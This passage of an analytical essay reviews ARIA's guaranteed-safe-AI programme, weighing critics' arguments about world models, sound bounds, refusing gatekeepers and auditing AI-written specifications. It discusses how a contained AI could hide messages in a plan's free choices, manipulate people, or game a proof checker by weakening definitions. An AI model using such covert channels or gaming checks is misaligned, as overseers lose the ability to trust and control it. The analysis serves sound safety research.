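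The programme's answer is to model the rest of the world as well. Dickson replies that nobody can do this for the most serious threats, and his main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus inside a complete human body for years to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

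The simulation would also need initial data, and Dickson thinks collecting them could be harder than writing the model. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. He doesn't expect AI to solve these problems in time, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on them, and he thinks an AI that merely equals those experts may not change much.

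A reader commented under Dickson's essay that it attacked a proposal nobody had made, since the original idea was a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has said something similar. He and Tegmark assumed that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would only have to refuse everything else, so a proof about the machine would not need a model of the human body.

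The reply is partly fair, but the 2023 paper also says that AI systems would release biological designs only if these were provably safe for humans, so Dickson did not invent the stronger claim. And when a researcher wants to make a sequence that isn't on the list, the board still has to decide whether it is safe, using the same incomplete knowledge of biology.

Hatfield-Dodds said that the same paper asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He objects to world models in general because they replace the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Unlike a list, a proof based on a world model covers every combination of events that the model allows, including ones nobody thought of, but this is only useful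 if the model is accurate.

The commenters on the 2023 post were more interested in the cost. Segerie and Kolly reported Dalrymple's view that the project would be one of humanity's most significant scientific efforts, but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. One commenter tested this on a very modest safety property, that a computer's screen truthfully shows which program is running. An AI system might tamper with the screen through a *zero-day*, a flaw still unknown to the software's makers. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or whether people would have to verify all the software and hardware first. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the comparison with the collider would fail.

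Another participant answered that the model needn't include the flaws, because the system could refuse any action for which the model cannot rule out an exploit. The commenter agreed that this is easier than certifying a whole computer, but foresaw no method that would do it and still let the AI system compete with unrestricted ones.

A reader of Dickson's essay who favours verified code gave a harder example, in which a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and the series triggers a bug that nobody has found. One could prove that the program meets its specification, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in other people's software would require a model of all that software. A gatekeeper that blocked whatever it couldn't prove safe would have to cut the program off from every unverified machine.

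A later reviewer of the 2023 post, who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person, found it "quite implausible" that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory by this method, and considered such a factory a minimum for AI to be useful. The pressure vessel in the last section shows why this is hard. It needed about half a dozen assumptions that only measurement or judgement could support, so a factory with a thousand such devices would need about 6,000. If each assumption had one chance in a thousand of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all of them held would be about 0.25 per cent. The real odds would be better, because identical machines share assumptions and many errors do no harm, but a large model clearly needs either very reliable assumptions or wide margins.

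The same reviewer doubted that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider, which cost several billion pounds. ARIA's £59 million is perhaps one or two per cent of that, so the programme could not settle the question of scale by building the whole model. It could only test the method on smaller systems.

A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected to the idea that the model would need "only" quantum chemistry and the levels above it. Simulating the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and chemists still cannot reliably predict which materials will be superconductors. Omohundro replies to this sort of objection that engineers don't simulate atoms. The world has about five million bridges, some of them centuries old, and their builders relied on design rules, tables of material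 strengths and knowledge of where the rules apply.

Bridges are good evidence that simple models can support strong claims, but bridge designers don't search for places where their design rules are wrong. Suppose one in every 10,000 designs tried is bad but passes the rules. An engineer who tries 20 designs has about a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting one of these, while an AI system that tries a million will hit about a hundred. If the bad designs also look cheap or efficient, the system will tend to choose them. This is why the programme wants sound models, not just models that are accurate on average. Hatfield-Dodds mainly disagrees about whether anyone can supply sound models.

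### True but loose, or tight but false

In his 2025 comment, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. A vacuous bound is too loose to be useful, such as one that puts the chance of an accident at no more than 100 per cent. He knew the proposal well because he had attended the workshop that drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, though he declined to become a co-author.

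The two ranges for the component's failure rate showed the same difficulty on a small scale. The wide range gave a true bound but made the checker refuse a good system, while the narrow range could let a bad one through. Critics expect the gap between the two to be enormous for anything as complicated as a factory or a virus. The people who write a model will also be under pressure only to narrow its ranges. A refused system costs its owner money immediately, so the owner has a reason to ask for a slightly narrower range, whereas nobody notices a false assumption until something goes wrong.

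Ammann replied in 2025 that a model has to be true but need not be exact. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be right without complete knowledge of the system. This also answers much of Dickson's argument about starting data, because if a model allows for a range of starting conditions, its users don't need to know which one is real.

The distinction is correct, but it doesn't show that the true claim will be useful. If a vaccine spoils above 8 degrees, a proof that it stays below 50 is useless. How useful a bound can be depends partly on how the system behaves. In an insulated tank, differences in starting temperature tend to even out, so the range of possible temperatures narrows over time. In a system where small differences double every day, an uncertainty of 0.1 degrees grows to 12.8 degrees in a week. Ammann accepts that the approach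 suits systems that scientists understand well and where this kind of chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

Ammann's evidence that simple models can be good enough is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which they found they could represent with three extra springs. She says the robot could beat most humans.

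This shows that a crude model can capture a messy piece of physics well enough for a machine to act on it, a possibility Dickson's essay rather neglects. But this result is little evidence of soundness. A player who misjudges one shot in twenty can still win matches, whereas that error rate would invalidate a safety proof. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how wrong the springs can be, and suggests a run-time monitor that would hand over to a backup controller when the ball departs from the simulation.

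Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" if people really believed they had a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. His case against the word "guarantee" is better. A researcher who works on the approach made the same complaint in the discussion, saying that a method shouldn't be called guaranteed safe if it needs other layers of protection to catch its errors.

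Ammann also argues that a proof doesn't have to look far ahead. In one design, the proof covers only the next few steps and shows that a cautious backup controller could still bring the system back to safety from wherever those steps lead. Dickson had written that the best anyone could hope for was guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, so their positions are closer here than they appear. The design works for a car, which can stop, but it helps much less with irreversible actions, such as releasing a virus.

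### The virus that cannot enter a cell

Ammann responds to Dickson's point about DNA with her most ambitious example. She agrees that scientists would need an impossible amount of data and computing to predict how often an infected person will cough. But to guarantee that a virus will not infect anyone, she argues, they "just" have to show that it cannot get into human cells. They would pair each protein that the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether that pair could let the virus in. The interaction happens within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, so they would not need to model the rest of the body.

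This improves on simulating a whole person because it replaces an impossible question with a smaller one whose answer would settle the matter, at least for infection by that route. As she says, it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, because they too have to enter cells.

The smaller model would need a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a virus makes 30 proteins and human cells carry 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, which gives 90,000 pairs. If the bounds are loose enough to raise a false alarm on one harmless pair in a thousand, a harmless virus will set off about 90 alarms, and the checker will refuse it. If the errors were independent, the rate would have to be no more than about one pair in 130,000 for half of all harmless viruses to pass. In practice false alarms would probably cluster on a few sticky proteins, so more harmless viruses would pass at the same average rate.

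The check may also be too narrow to rule out harm. HIV usually needs two different human proteins, one after the other, to enter a cell, so a check that tested each protein alone might miss it. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a model of bare proteins would leave out. Dickson adds that a sequence could do harm without being a virus, for example if somebody inserted it into human DNA with a gene-editing tool.

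The obvious fix is to flag anything that binds to a human cell, and Ammann's fuller proposal does something close to this. She admits that flagging on binding alone would also catch many useful sequences, including drugs. She therefore proposes developing antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein and refusing to synthesise only the sequences for which no antibody can be found. Health services would then watch for the proteins and make the antibodies where needed.

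Each repair moves the example further from a proof about a model. Laboratory tests and clinical trials have to establish whether an antibody works in people. That may be a good way to protect a population, but it is a different kind of assurance from the one the example was meant to illustrate. Ammann describes the scheme as beyond current capabilities and offers it partly as an illustration, so treating it as a finished design would be unfair.

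### When the checker refuses everything

Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, accepts that loose bounds are likely. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he calls paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing, "the most likely failure mode". He doesn't regard this as a disaster, because a plan the checker rejects causes no accident.

He also thinks a cautious model would still allow some valuable tasks. His example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly changing existing buildings, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. He concedes that such tasks may not be enough to end the period of acute danger from AI.

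The reply covers only bounds that are too loose, which lead to refusals. A tight but false bound leads to an approval, and nothing in the proof reveals the error. Refusal is also safe only if everyone obeys it. A company whose gatekeeper rejects most plans can remove the gatekeeper, or lose business to a competitor without one. In 2023 Dalrymple relied on international limits on computing power to prevent this. In the second thesis, Ammann no longer expects such agreement in time, so a gatekeeper that refuses too much would now have to survive market competition.

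Dalrymple himself gave the whole plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time, and said he would love to hear of a more feasible one.

Joe Collman, another participant in these discussions, raised a different worry about cautious specifications. If a specification required less than one catastrophe in a thousand years, he argued, many of the ways to meet it could still be highly undesirable, because it wouldn't include everything that people care about. Such a plan would pass the check, and it would be neither a refusal nor an accident in Dalrymple's sense.

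### Terms about the mind

People can define terms such as temperature or entry into a cell, even though true and useful numbers for them are hard to find. Other terms in a safety specification lack an agreed definition. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. Its designers cannot know whether a given answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they don't know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when shown out of context, and it isn't clear whether that counts as misinformation.

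Ammann agrees that formally specifying safety for open conversation seems intractable, and she doesn't propose the approach for chatbots. But she says the approach is meant for AI systems so capable that people may no longer be able to deal with them directly, because the systems could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had studied automatic programming asked her to sketch either a sound over-approximation of human psychology or a specification that would rule out exploiting it.

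Her post already proposed a partial answer, keeping the AI system away from people. The system would work inside a secure container and release only solutions to formally stated problems. Each solution would need a proof that it is the only correct one, so that the system couldn't hide messages in it. The system could then either give that answer or decline, so it could communicate at most one bit of information.

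This idea suits problems that have a single answer, but most useful plans leave many choices open. If the plan for a solar farm contains 1,000 yes-or-no choices that don't affect safety, the AI system could use them to encode a message of about 125 characters. Ammann suggests setting a limit on this freedom where uniqueness is too hard to prove. Designers could also ask for the cheapest plan, but proving that no cheaper plan exists is usually much harder than proving that a plan is safe.

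Even a plan with no hidden message can affect people by changing the world around them. Dalrymple wrote that very capable systems should affect people's minds only through the achievement of goals that people had agreed in advance. Collman objected that this assures people only that a malicious superintelligence can't manipulate them directly, and he expects more from something called "guaranteed safe". An AI system could mislead people by leaving information out, and a penalty on complicated plans wouldn't necessarily prevent that. He also thought that such simple penalties would remove helpful surprises along with harmful ones.

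Dalrymple proposed to counter AI persuasion by penalising divergence from a world without powerful AI, in a model that leaves human behaviour largely open. Wei Dai, who had raised the problem, pointed out that almost anything a useful system does will have distant effects on people. The definition of divergence therefore has to allow those effects and still rule out propaganda.

The penalty can depend heavily on how the model represents people's choices. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and the penalty is the largest number who might act differently than they would have without the AI system. The model could treat people's choices with and without the system as two unrelated unknowns. Or it could treat them as one shared unknown, so people behave identically in both cases unless the system's actions reach them.

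| What the AI system does | Penalty if the choices are unrelated | Penalty if the choices are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Installs solar panels while 40 people watch | 1,000 | 40, or up to 1,000 if those people influence others |
| Broadcasts propaganda to everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With unrelated choices, the penalty is the same whatever the system does, so it gives the system no reason either to interfere with people or to leave them alone. With shared choices, doing nothing scores best, as Dalrymple intends. But if the 40 onlookers can react in any way and can influence their neighbours, installing the solar panels scores as badly as spreading the propaganda. To let the robots work, the modellers have to assume that watching a robot install a panel changes people's behaviour very little. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a claim about human psychology, and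 the scheme was supposed to work without such claims.

Dalrymple also recognised that somebody could cause the problem deliberately. In the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, he wrote that they could replace the provision that leaves human behaviour open with a detailed model of how the nervous system responds to language. The same proof-checking machinery would then approve plans that use persuasion. He classed this as misuse, to be prevented by controlling who has access to powerful AI. A better model of people would make the scheme more useful but also more dangerous, and he preferred to do without one.

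### Since the exchange

In his 2025 comment, Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware". He said he would love to see a demonstration project, and perhaps lose a bet he had made. No outcome of the bet seems to be public. Another participant thought this was unfair, because the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues was then less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test the approach.

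Some sympathisers were impatient too. One of the two people who wrote the 2023 post later reviewed it. He praised Dalrymple's success in raising money and building coalitions, but said the complete lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. The post had suggested an early test in a video game, an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy for half a year replied that he had no idea what that phrase could mean, and that Kosoy couldn't guess either. A later ARIA funding call did invite small prototypes of the full workflow, in settings such as Atari games.

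ARIA then cancelled the two parts of the programme most likely to answer the critics: the machine-learning work on a general-purpose workflow and the grants for physical applications. The remaining work includes HASH's supply-chain prototypes, which run on artificial data, and the Petri-net model of the nitrogen tank, whose proofs don't yet cover the full version. There seems to be no public demonstration in which a proof about a sound model governs an advanced AI system acting on a real physical process. The defence that it was too early for one has become weaker since 2025. Still, this doesn't confirm the critics' prediction that an attempt would fail, because ARIA gave up the most relevant attempts for other reasons before they could fail or succeed.

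The programme's expectations about formal proof have held up well. In 2025 Ammann expected AI to make it much easier, and cited a rise in scores from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on a standard test of automated theorem proving. AI systems have since advanced far beyond that test. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications, and faster proofs don't resolve that doubt.

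The programme has moved to cybersecurity, an aim its critics dispute less. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that improving software security would be great, though he didn't consider it "really an AI safety agenda". Other participants disagreed, arguing that a stolen copy of a powerful AI system could defeat almost any plan for using the original safely. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a proposal for philanthropists, supports large and rapid spending on formal methods, but only to reduce the short-term danger from AI-assisted hacking. It expressly does not claim that they solve AI safety in general.

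Even verified software has the kind of gap that Dickson described. In a 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The library was written in the language Lean, and the fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that its programs need in order to run. The proof didn't cover the runtime. This sort of gap is easier to close than one in biology, because the runtime is itself a program that people can inspect and verify, and a single repair protects everything that runs on it.

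Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026) bears on this dilemma, although it isn't about the programme. It proves that, on its strict definitions, an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it may decline to answer. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that people rightly trust must therefore sometimes fall short of what a human could do. But one shortfall is enough to break the definition of human-level, so the theorem doesn't establish that such cases are common or important. A gatekeeper could have this limitation and still approve most of the plans that people need.

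Dalrymple's own view of the danger has also changed. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, Vendrov points to Dalrymple's recent statement that learning nearly all human concepts turns out to be the most efficient route to strategic ability. Dalrymple now thinks this makes it "much much easier" than he had believed to build AI systems that act well. Vendrov suggests that either AI models have misled Dalrymple or the technical problem of alignment is largely solved, and several commenters suspect that long conversations with AI systems can distort a researcher's judgement. The dispute affects how much inconvenience people should accept from a cautious world model, though not whether a world model can be true. A gatekeeper that refuses most plans is easier to justify if the AI system behind it is likely to be hostile.

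## The view that models answer to each other and not to reality

The critics and the programme's directors agree that a safety proof needs a model that matches the world, but disagree about whether people can write one. In *The Sun is Good*, Kevin Carlson denies that there is anything for a model to match. Carlson is a mathematician at the Topos Institute in Berkeley, which builds CatColab. He wrote the essay in the spring of 2025, and the institute published a shorter version, also titled *The Sun is Good* (2025), on its blog that May.

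Carlson wrote the essay for a fellowship with Cosmos Ventures, not for ARIA, and he was not on ARIA's list of the team for the institute's project, which Baez copied out in February 2025. But he is close to the programme. Baez (2025), in *ACT for Public Health*, names him and Evan Patterson as pioneers of CatColab, and ARIA largely funds the institute's British branch. The essay gives the view of one of CatColab's designers, which others in the programme may not share.

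### A model as a claim about what deserves attention

Carlson starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that the world in itself is a formless surge, which he called will. Separate objects exist only in the world as representation, where somebody perceives or thinks of them. Carlson holds that every model belongs to the world as representation. He treats a world model as a particular person's claim about what deserves attention, which in practice is the same as a claim about what is real. His examples include the formula for gross domestic product, a diagram of the pathways behind human cancers, and "God is love". He rejects the usual view that a model approximates the world, because the world in itself contains no objects for a model to resemble.

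Carlson still thinks models can be wrong. If somebody believes that vaccines cause autism, he says he can produce observations that contradict the belief. He would turn the belief into a range of quantitative models, each specifying how much autism a given number of vaccines causes and how soon, and argue that no reasonable choice of numbers works. The believer would add exceptions, Carlson would answer them, and they would presumably continue until both were exhausted. Carlson thinks neither of them would ever compare a model with the world itself.

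In the longer version, Carlson expects the believer to switch to another kind of evidence, such as three friends whose babies fell ill after their injections. He calls population statistics and personal testimony *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale. People can still translate part of one model into the other and see where they differ. His main example is a couple arguing about daily sunscreen. Bob cites mortality studies, and Alice talks about people she knew who tanned and later died. Underneath, Bob dislikes feeling pressured and half believes that the sun is good, while Alice takes his quibbles as a sign that he doesn't care about her. Carlson thinks that if they had drawn their models in CatColab, Alice could have seen that Bob never denied that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer.

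Carlson wants the same for public decisions such as a zoning plan for Berkeley. One resident's model may be that the city should never change, while another's projects house prices to 2035, and requiring everyone to use the second resident's language would shut out the first. He therefore proposes a shared method for constructing modelling languages, with partial translations between them. This suits a zoning dispute because the residents differ partly over what is worth protecting, which no measurement would settle. It also suits the parts of a safety specification that rest on judgement, such as which hospitals come first when vaccine runs short. But some questions, such as whether daily sunscreen lowers the death rate, have answers that don't depend on what Alice or Bob attends to.

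### What davidad and Lynch meant by "ground truth"

Carlson writes that there is no "ground truth" to compare models with. Two years earlier, davidad and Lynch had used the same phrase for a fully specified model used as the standard for judging models that need less computation. Their usage is compatible with Carlson's view because it compares one model with another.

However, their plan does include the world outside the models. They want models to predict how an action will change the probability of an outcome, given what people have observed. In their pandemic example, the observations include recorded cases, while the environment includes asymptomatic cases, people's movements and the virulence of each strain. The modeller has to treat unrecorded infections as real and estimate them.

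They also suggest that, at the most basic level, modellers could describe any system as a state of knowledge about the quantities people can observe. Two such descriptions combine by intersection, which keeps only what both allow, and they are consistent if anything remains. Suppose one model of a cold store allows temperatures from 2 to 6 degrees and another allows 5 to 9. The models are consistent, and together they allow 5 to 6 degrees. If the ranges did not overlap, at least one model would have to be false, whatever the temperature in the store.

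Overlapping ranges don't show that either model is true. If the store is at 12 degrees, the models are consistent but both are false. If it is at 7 degrees, the second model is true, but the combined model is false because the first wrongly excludes 7 degrees. When both models are true, the real temperature lies in both ranges, so the combined model is also true and usually tighter. That would help answer the critics' complaint that true models are too loose to use, but only if both models are true.

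### Two models of one epidemic

Suppose health officials in a town of 100,000 people have 200 current infections on record. Their model uses the same rates as the earlier epidemic (0.3 infections and 0.1 recoveries a day for each infected person), which gives about 60 new infections a day. In the hospital's model, one infected person in twenty needs a bed, so its three admissions a day also imply 60 new infections a day. The software can join the two models at the variables they share, and a proof checker will find no contradiction.

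In fact only one infected person in four takes a test. The town has 800 infected people and 240 new infections a day, and one in eighty infected people needs a hospital bed. The hospital got its figure of one in twenty by dividing admissions by positive tests, so both models rest on the same records and contain the same mistake.

An AI system schedules visits to the town's care home. Its specification requires the chance that an infectious person visits on any given day to stay below 5 per cent, and the system turns away everyone with a current positive test. In the joined model, this rule excludes every infected person, so a prover can show that the chance is zero. In the actual town, 600 of the 99,800 people without a positive test are infected. If the home's 20 daily visitors are typical of them, the chance that at least one is infectious is about 11 per cent.

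| Quantity | In the joined model | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| New infections recorded today | 60 | 60 |
| Hospital admissions today | 3 | 3 |
| Current infections on record after ten days | About 1,440 | About 1,320 |
| Current infections on record at the peak | About 30,000 | About 7,500 |
| Infected people in a random sample of 1,000 today | 2 | 8 |

The officials' records do little at first to help them spot the mistake, because recorded infections start out growing by 20 per cent a day whatever fraction of people take tests. After ten days, recorded infections are about 8 per cent below the model's prediction, which the officials could attribute to people being more careful. The gap becomes obvious only when the town starts to run out of susceptible people, much earlier than the model predicts. A random sample could reveal the mistake on the first day. If the model were right, a sample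 of 1,000 would contain eight or more infected people only about one time in a thousand.

Carlson has a good reply to this. A swab does not show the world directly, because interpreting it takes a model of the test. If the test wrongly reports an infection in 0.6 per cent of healthy people, about eight swabs in 1,000 will be positive even when only two people are infected, so the officials could keep their model and blame the test. They could then try the test on swabs stored from before the disease existed. About six positives per 1,000 would suggest that the test was at fault, while none in several thousand would suggest that the model was. Interpreting the result takes a model at every step, but no one's model determines what the result will be.

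His point about attention does explain how the mistake arose, since neither modeller was attending to people who skip tests, though a school nurse might have been. Suppose she knows of eight pupils who are ill at home with the usual symptoms and have not taken a test. Adding her model to the other two could expose the contradiction, as Carlson would hope, but only if somebody writes a translation from "ill at home" to "infected". Without that translation, her model shares no variable with the others, and all three are consistent.

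### Corfield's arrows

ARIA also funds the philosopher David Corfield's project, Philosophical Applied Category Theory. ARIA says he is exploring graded modal logic, type theory and causality to develop conceptual tools for the rest of the programme. In a February talk, *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield (2025) applies category theory's emphasis on arrows to the behaviour of systems. Like Carlson's view, this emphasis makes relations basic. But Corfield is describing a method for studying mathematical objects. He draws no conclusion about whether models answer to reality, and he does not discuss how a label such as "infected" comes to stand for particular people.

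One of his illustrations has an arrow from a sample into a population and another from the population to people's ages. The town's records can be drawn the same way, with an arrow from each record to the one infection it describes. Both modellers assumed that every infection has a record, but only a quarter do. Category theory can express precisely whether a model assumes complete or partial records, which would help an auditor notice the assumption, but somebody still has to find out whether it is true.

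In *Charles Peirce, Inference and Category Theory*, Corfield (2025) also returns to an old idea of his, which he counts among his lines of thought for ARIA. He proposes that the American philosopher Charles Peirce's three modes of inference correspond to three problems about arrows. For example, one arrow might run from patients to their diseases, another from diseases to symptoms, and a third from patients directly to symptoms. Deduction composes the first two to predict each patient's symptoms. Induction looks for the arrow from diseases to symptoms, using patients whose diseases and symptoms are already known. Abduction uses patients' symptoms, and the symptoms each disease causes, to guess each patient's disease.

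These problems don't always have a solution. If two patients with the same disease have different symptoms, no arrow from diseases to symptoms fits, and the modeller has to split the disease in two or allow for chance. Observation therefore matters in this scheme, because the arrow from patients to symptoms records what doctors saw, and the mathematics takes that arrow as given.

### Consistency as a target for proof

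The programme comes closest to Carlson in the second thesis, where Ammann writes that models of climate, epidemics, ecosystems and economies draw on many kinds of evidence, have uncertain causes and may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". She doesn't define consistency. If it means only that the parts of a model don't contradict each other, the town's joined model passes. It could also include agreement with observations, which her run-time monitors would check. That is a better target, although the town's model would have nearly met it for ten days.

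The database she plans for the programme has a similar limit. It would accept some new entries only with a proof, and any theorem in it would be "guaranteed true (modulo the proof checker and its axioms)". In the town, the assumption that every infected person has a positive test would be one of the axioms. When two teams' versions conflict, the software would identify the constraint they violate, but the officials' version and the hospital's would not conflict.

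Ammann says the goal for scientific models is to make them easier to audit and more useful for science and major decisions, rather than to achieve "certified autonomy". Consistency is a reasonable aim for a model that people treat as advice and keep correcting. A participant in *Philosophically Applied Category Theory*, a Category Theory Zulip thread with Corfield, observes that many epidemic models only need to guide governments for the next few weeks, and that epidemiologists expect to update them constantly. The updates work because new data keep arriving.

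It will be hard to keep such models apart from those that carry guarantees. Ammann lists epidemiology under scientific modelling and vaccine supply chains under operational decision-support, where she hopes for recommendations with checkable guarantees. But planning vaccine supply requires a demand forecast, which may well come from an epidemic model. If that model has passed only a consistency test, a guarantee that relies on its forecast is no better founded than the forecast itself.

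The Topos Institute's descriptions of CatColab give evidence both for and against this view. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the notes published with the source code, models should work together "without privileging any viewpoint as primary". The institute also writes on its website that it wants to combine people's models as automatically "as is consistent with finding truth". Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025), published three weeks after Carlson's essay, describes plans to let users attach tables of data to their models and to help them verify designs against specifications. Observations could enter through those tables. However, the planned safeguards are those of a database and would accept a table showing 200 infections.

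### Whether a guarantee can do without truth

If there is no real system for models to refer to, an over-approximation can only be sound relative to another model. Each model in a chain may be sound relative to a more detailed one, but it is meaningless to ask whether the most detailed model is sound.

On this view, the proofs would still be valid, since Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee relative to a world model. But they could no longer estimate how often the guarantee holds in reality, because that estimate depends on the probability that the model is wrong at each step. The care home's manager would have a valid proof about a model but could not even ask how likely it was to protect the residents.

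The programme can avoid this view without a theory of the world in itself. Appel and Kosoy's definition of a true model is enough, because it refers only to how the environment behaves. To use it, people have to agree on what counts as an infectious visitor, and that may take the kind of argument Carlson describes. Once they agree, whether one came on Tuesday doesn't depend on their opinions. Carlson seems to accept this when he says that observations can contradict the belief about vaccines, which would be impossible if the people arguing could choose what was observed. He is right that nobody can check a model without relying on other models. This makes checking harder, but the environment's behaviour still determines whether the model is true.

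Some of the funded researchers think of their work this way. Capucci, in a comment under Baez's post, described it as "next-gen control theory" for safety-critical processes such as balancing electricity grids. A grid controller measures the frequency, compares it with the target and corrects the difference. The controller would be useless if it could compare the frequency only with another model's prediction.

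Correction by argument also works badly when one side is an AI system. Carlson expects debates to end in exhaustion, and AI systems don't get tired. He would let them only suggest changes to a person's own model, and the person would decide whether to accept them, partly because he thinks AI systems tend to reproduce the views of the typical author online. The programme expects AI agents to write far more of the models than Carlson would allow. This makes independent measurements more important, because an agent cannot change a thermometer reading by arguing.

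## Whether people can audit models that AI agents write

The programme has changed its plan for who writes the models. In the first thesis, Dalrymple expected AI "copilots" of roughly human ability to write them with experts supervising. People and AI systems would discuss each part in threads, much as programmers review one another's code. ARIA described Myers's project as helping "stakeholders, domain experts, and computer aides" design a model together. In the second thesis, Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to produce the models, specifications and proofs, and to be the heaviest users of the modelling language.

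One of the programme's best defences against the ontology identification problem is that the people who write a model know what each variable stands for. This defence is weaker when an AI agent writes the model, because people then have to work out what each variable means from the definitions. They are still better off than the designers of Arbital's diamond machine, because they can read every definition.

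Ammann thinks people can leave most of what AI agents write unread. She cites an AI system that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job she says would have taken engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody can carefully read everything that a fleet of such agents writes. She proposes that people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. This can save a lot of reading with ordinary software, where a short specification may govern a long program. It saves less with a world model, because the model is itself an assumption of any proof about it.

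### What a proof checker leaves for people

Finding proofs used to take the most work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's cybersecurity call. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Given only a specification, AI models wrote a program and a proof that it met the specification in 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it didn't test whether AI systems can write one that matches what somebody wants.

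Mathematics shows how little people may have to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A reader who trusts the proof checker needs to read only that statement and the definitions it uses, not the enormous computer-checked proof. Reading them still matters because the checker does not test whether the statement is the intended one. If somebody left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the search for a proof would fail. But if somebody wrote a statement that covered only *n* = 4, the search would succeed, because Fermat himself proved that case, and the checker would accept a far weaker theorem.

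Fermat's theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, whose definitions many mathematicians have checked. A model of a vaccine supply chain has its own definitions of delay, spoilage and priority, which perhaps only a few people will ever read. Unlike mathematical definitions, these also have to fit real shipments.

In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple says that a trusted proof checker gives an AI system feedback that is much harder to "reward hack" (score well on without doing the task), because a proof has to cover every case, while a test covers only some. This advantage holds as long as someone other than the agent has set the specification. An agent that also writes the definitions may find it easiest to get a proof by weakening one of them.

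This can happen even if the agent is honest. A definition that is too strict makes the proof fail, so the agent goes back and corrects it, but one that is too lenient lets the proof succeed, so nothing prompts the agent to check it again. An agent that starts with five faults of each kind will tend to correct the strict ones, leaving the auditors mostly with faults that make unsafe systems look safe. It would help to settle the definitions before the agent starts searching for a proof, and to alert people whenever an agent changes one later.

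### One rule and five audit tools

Suppose a pharmacist writes in a company's manual that a shipment of vaccine "may spend no more than two hours above 8 degrees", meaning two hours in total. An AI agent turns the sentence into a formal rule that each unbroken warm period may last at most two hours. A shipment that is warm for 90 minutes, cool for an hour and warm for another 90 minutes then passes, even though it spent three hours above 8 degrees. Five of the tools that Ammann wants could help the pharmacist find the mistake.

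The first is translation between plain language, diagrams and formal statements. If a program converts the formal rule into English by fixed rules, the pharmacist will read that every unbroken period above 8 degrees lasts at most two hours, and she may notice that this differs from the manual. If a language model converts it, the result may well be the manual's sentence, which she will approve. Diagrams avoid this risk when software draws them directly from the model, but a diagram of shipments moving between warehouses would not show how the rule counts minutes.

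She could also look through sample trajectories, which are simulated histories of the system. Suppose that in 2 per cent of shipments, several short warm periods add up to more than two hours. If she looks at 20 random histories, there is about a 67 per cent chance that none of them shows this. Random samples are good for spotting errors about ordinary days but often miss errors about rare ones.

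Counterexamples can be more efficient, but the search has to look for histories that the agent's rule allows and the pharmacist would not. The usual search, for histories in which the system breaks its specification, would miss the bad shipment because the rule is too lenient and allows it. One method is to have agents write several formal versions of the same sentence, then search for a history that some versions allow and others forbid. The pharmacist then only has to decide whether a shipment with two warm periods of 90 minutes should pass. If all the versions contain the same misreading, the search will not find that shipment and she will not be asked about it.

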